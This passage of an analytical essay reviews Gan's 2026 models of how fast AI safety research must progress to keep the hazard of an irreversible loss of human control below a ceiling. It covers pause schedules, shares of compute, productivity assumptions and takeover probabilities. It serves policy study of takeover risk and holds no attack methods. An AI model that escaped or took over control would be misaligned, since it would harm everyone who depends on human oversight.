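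Equal multipliers preserve the ratio of safety progress to capability progress that existed before AI helped with either. If safety research was falling behind at that ratio, it will keep falling behind, and faster. The knowledge developers need may also grow. If each further step in capability takes more safety work than the last, 118h might not be enough even for a field that was keeping up when the interval began.

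The timing of the learning matters as well as the total over the interval. A company that learns 95h in the last two months has learned it too late for the models it built in the first eight months.

### A model with a limit on danger

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) ties the amount of safety knowledge a company must have to how dangerous its AI models are. The paper's model covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it stops short of superintelligence. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months and is divided as above, with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

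The danger is an irreversible loss of human control. Gan expresses it as a hazard, the rate per month at which the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Some danger comes from having a model in use, and grows with every month it stays in use. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how large the step is, however long it takes. Bostrom introduced this distinction in *Superintelligence*. He called the second kind "step risk", and the philosopher Toby Ord calls it "transition risk", as Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, notes. Gan compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering: every day in thin air weakens a climber, while the chance of a fall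 depends on the distance climbed. In the model,

hazard = (danger per month + danger per step × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Slower development leaves the total danger from steps unchanged but adds months of exposure at each level of capability. It reduces risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to make up for that exposure.

Safety research adds to S at a rate that depends on its share of the company's compute. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn it by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Multiplying the share by 20, from 5% to 100%, therefore makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

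| Share of compute on safety | Months to halve the hazard of later models |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.9 |

### Seventeen months of learning

Gan asks whether a government could keep two promises at once. The first is to keep the hazard at or below about 0.049 a month, or roughly 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline represents the time a rival country would take to catch up, and it gives the company at most 30 months in total.

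Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone. At that rate, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within eight days. To get below the ceiling, the company has to reduce this hazard by a factor of about 57, or about 5.8 halvings. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so compliance takes at least 17.2 months on any schedule, whether the company pauses, slows down or changes the order of its research.

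The minimum fits into 30 months, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, the company cannot keep both promises under any rule.

The 17.2 months also leave no compute for building better models, so Gan works out a schedule that a company could follow:

1. For 12 months, the company spends all its compute on safety research and does not advance capability.
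2. It then resumes development at the original pace. Its compute has quadrupled by this time, so capability research takes only 12.5% of it.
3. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until the period ends in month 30. Customers get nothing before then.

Both promises hold under this schedule as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's fitted value. In the model, at the full fitted value, the probability of catastrophe is 2% under this schedule, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research is only 69% as productive, the probability under this schedule rises to 8%.

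Customers lose the full value of the service over the first two years but only 13% of it over five years, because compute keeps growing and most of the five-year value comes late. If the government could be confident of the fitted productivity, it could use a version with 7.5 months of initial learning, in which customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years and an 8% risk would remain.

### Where the numbers come from

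Gan says the inputs are judgments, not estimates. The main ones come from the AI Futures Project's post on pacing, which offers them "for the sake of example". The post supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. It also supposes that outside assessors could limit each company's risk and lower that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

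The estimate of safety research productivity is based even less directly on evidence. Gan assumes that the whole reduction from 75% to 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research keeps its 5% share and compute doesn't grow. The knowledge gained in that year then has to cut the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, a rate of 8.3% a month. With the assumed returns to compute, this becomes 2.9 months per halving.

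But besides giving researchers more time, the regime in the AI Futures Project's post would reward companies for withdrawing a misaligned model, choosing safer designs and paying for more monitoring. If some of the reduction in risk comes from these measures, a year of research achieves less than Gan infers. If the post had put the reduced risk at 60% instead of 40%, the same method would give nearly seven months per halving.

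The 75% figure matters less to whether both promises can be kept. Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the minimum productivity stays at 57% each time. This is partly because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, so the final model is still 57 times too dangerous. The ceiling is also a modelling choice. Gan set it so that one way of enforcing it would use exactly the permitted year of delay.

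The structure of the argument holds even if the inputs change. A company can find the minimum time by dividing the number of times it needs to halve the hazard by the fastest rate at which research can halve it. It would have to measure both, and nobody has yet measured safety research by how much it reduces the hazard.

### Calendar time by assumption

In the main scenario, safety learning depends on safety research's share of compute and the number of months, not on the amount of compute or the ability of the models that help with the research. At full speed, compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, and better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute. With square-root returns to compute, capability research ends up 28 times as fast as it began, while a safety team with a constant share of compute learns no faster in the last month than in the first.

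*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which applies the same model to agreements between countries, explicitly assumes that knowledge grows at a constant rate in calendar time for a fixed safety share. A year at the usual share multiplies the hazard of all later models by about 0.36, however powerful the company's AI has become. In the learning integral, this means the capability multiplier rises while the safety multiplier stays constant. Because the model assumes that calendar time governs safety learning, the 17.2-month figure is not evidence for it.

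Gan's figures show how much the assumption matters. Capability research takes 18 months to make progress that would have taken 81 months at its initial pace. If safety research sped up just as much, the company would do 81 months' worth of safety research in those 18 months.

| Safety research at a 5% share of compute | Speed at the end compared with the start | Halvings of the hazard in 18 months |
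|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, as in the main scenario | 1 | 2.2 |
| Productivity rises threefold with capability | 3 | 3.1 |
| The part that uses compute grows with the square root of the amount | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Speeds up as much as capability research | 28 | 10 |

Before allowing for safety knowledge, the danger in the model grows about 1,200-fold over the period, or a little over ten doublings. At the constant rate, safety research offsets about two of those doublings. If it sped up as much as capability research, it would offset nearly all of them, and the hazard would stay below the ceiling at full speed, without a pause. This calculation holds Gan's danger figures fixed. Someone who believed in equal speed-ups and still put the full-speed risk at 75% would have to assume AI models are far more dangerous than those figures imply, because the 75% already allows for the safety research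 done along the way.

Gan tests two variants, the threefold rise and the growth with compute. Both leave safety research far behind capability research, so no published result covers the case where the two keep pace.

The assumption also affects how the model ranks policies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the risk falls from 75% to 54% when three competing companies raise their safety share from 5% to 25% without slowing down. It falls to 4% when a common rule stretches the period from 18 to 69 months and the safety share stays at 5%. Raising the share fivefold makes learning only 1.6 times as fast, while the longer period allows almost four times as much learning. The longer period would have a smaller advantage if safety research sped up as AI models improved, because much of its speed would then depend on how capable they were.

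Gan also finds that the source of extra safety compute matters. Taking it from customers leaves every model's arrival date unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays each model. The delay gives safety researchers more months to prepare for each model, but people also spend longer exposed to it. At a typical allocation in the scenario, a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a unit taken from customers. The delay is modest because compute keeps growing. Halving capability research's share of compute lengthens the 18 months to about 22.

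### When the extra time comes

Under the assumption of a constant rate, a company should take its extra time early. Gan values a month's pause at a given moment as

hazard saved = knowledge gained × hazard still to come − hazard of the current model

At the start, with the safety share at 5%, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as development proceeds, because new knowledge has less future danger to reduce and the model already in use becomes more dangerous. After about month 16 the value is negative, so a pause adds more risk than it removes.

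The AI Futures Project argues the opposite. It considers time late in the takeoff much more valuable, because moving too fast is riskier then and smarter AIs can do more useful safety research. In the learning integral, a month's pause adds h × m_s ÷ 12 to what researchers learn. With a constant safety multiplier of 5, that is about 0.4h at any point in the interval. If the safety multiplier keeps up with the capability multiplier, a month adds about 0.4h at the start and 167h at the end.

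Gan examines this disagreement by letting safety research become more productive as models improve and letting knowledge lose value as models change. The table covers a 12-month pause in which all the compute for capability research goes to safety. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
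|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Loss of knowledge does the most damage. It doubles the risk after the pause, and choosing a better start date removes little of the added risk. Higher productivity alone does not change the best start date, because most of the increase comes in the last few months, when the models are already dangerous. Even when both changes together move the start to month 9, the company has covered less than a fifth of the distance in capability.

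The two changes also affect the schedule in which the company learns first and then resumes development. If half of the knowledge no longer applies at the end, the schedule exceeds the ceiling even at the fitted productivity. If productivity triples and all knowledge lasts, the schedule gains very little, because the company does much of its research early, with models that don't yet help much. The minimum productivity for keeping both promises falls from 57% of the fitted value to 22%, but a company could get close to 22% only by doing its safety research with the most capable models.

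If productivity triples, half the knowledge is lost and the ceiling is about three times as high as Gan's, the company can keep both promises only by starting the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause leaves the final models with too little protection, and a later one starts after the hazard has passed the ceiling.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that for many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to human-level capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. He asks what is best for people already alive, so his answer depends on what they would lose by waiting as well as on how fast researchers learn.

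Gan's preference for early learning also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, for example because such an AI is still under control and can help align its successors. An interval that extends to superintelligence has no such end point. Gan tests a version in which the danger from models in use continues after that point and declines as research goes on. One of the rules Gan compares lets companies do AI research only with older models, which slows them down mostly at the end. This rule lowers the risk by 7 percentage points in the main scenario and by 30 in the version with continuing danger, because knowledge gained late can then still reduce the danger over a long period.
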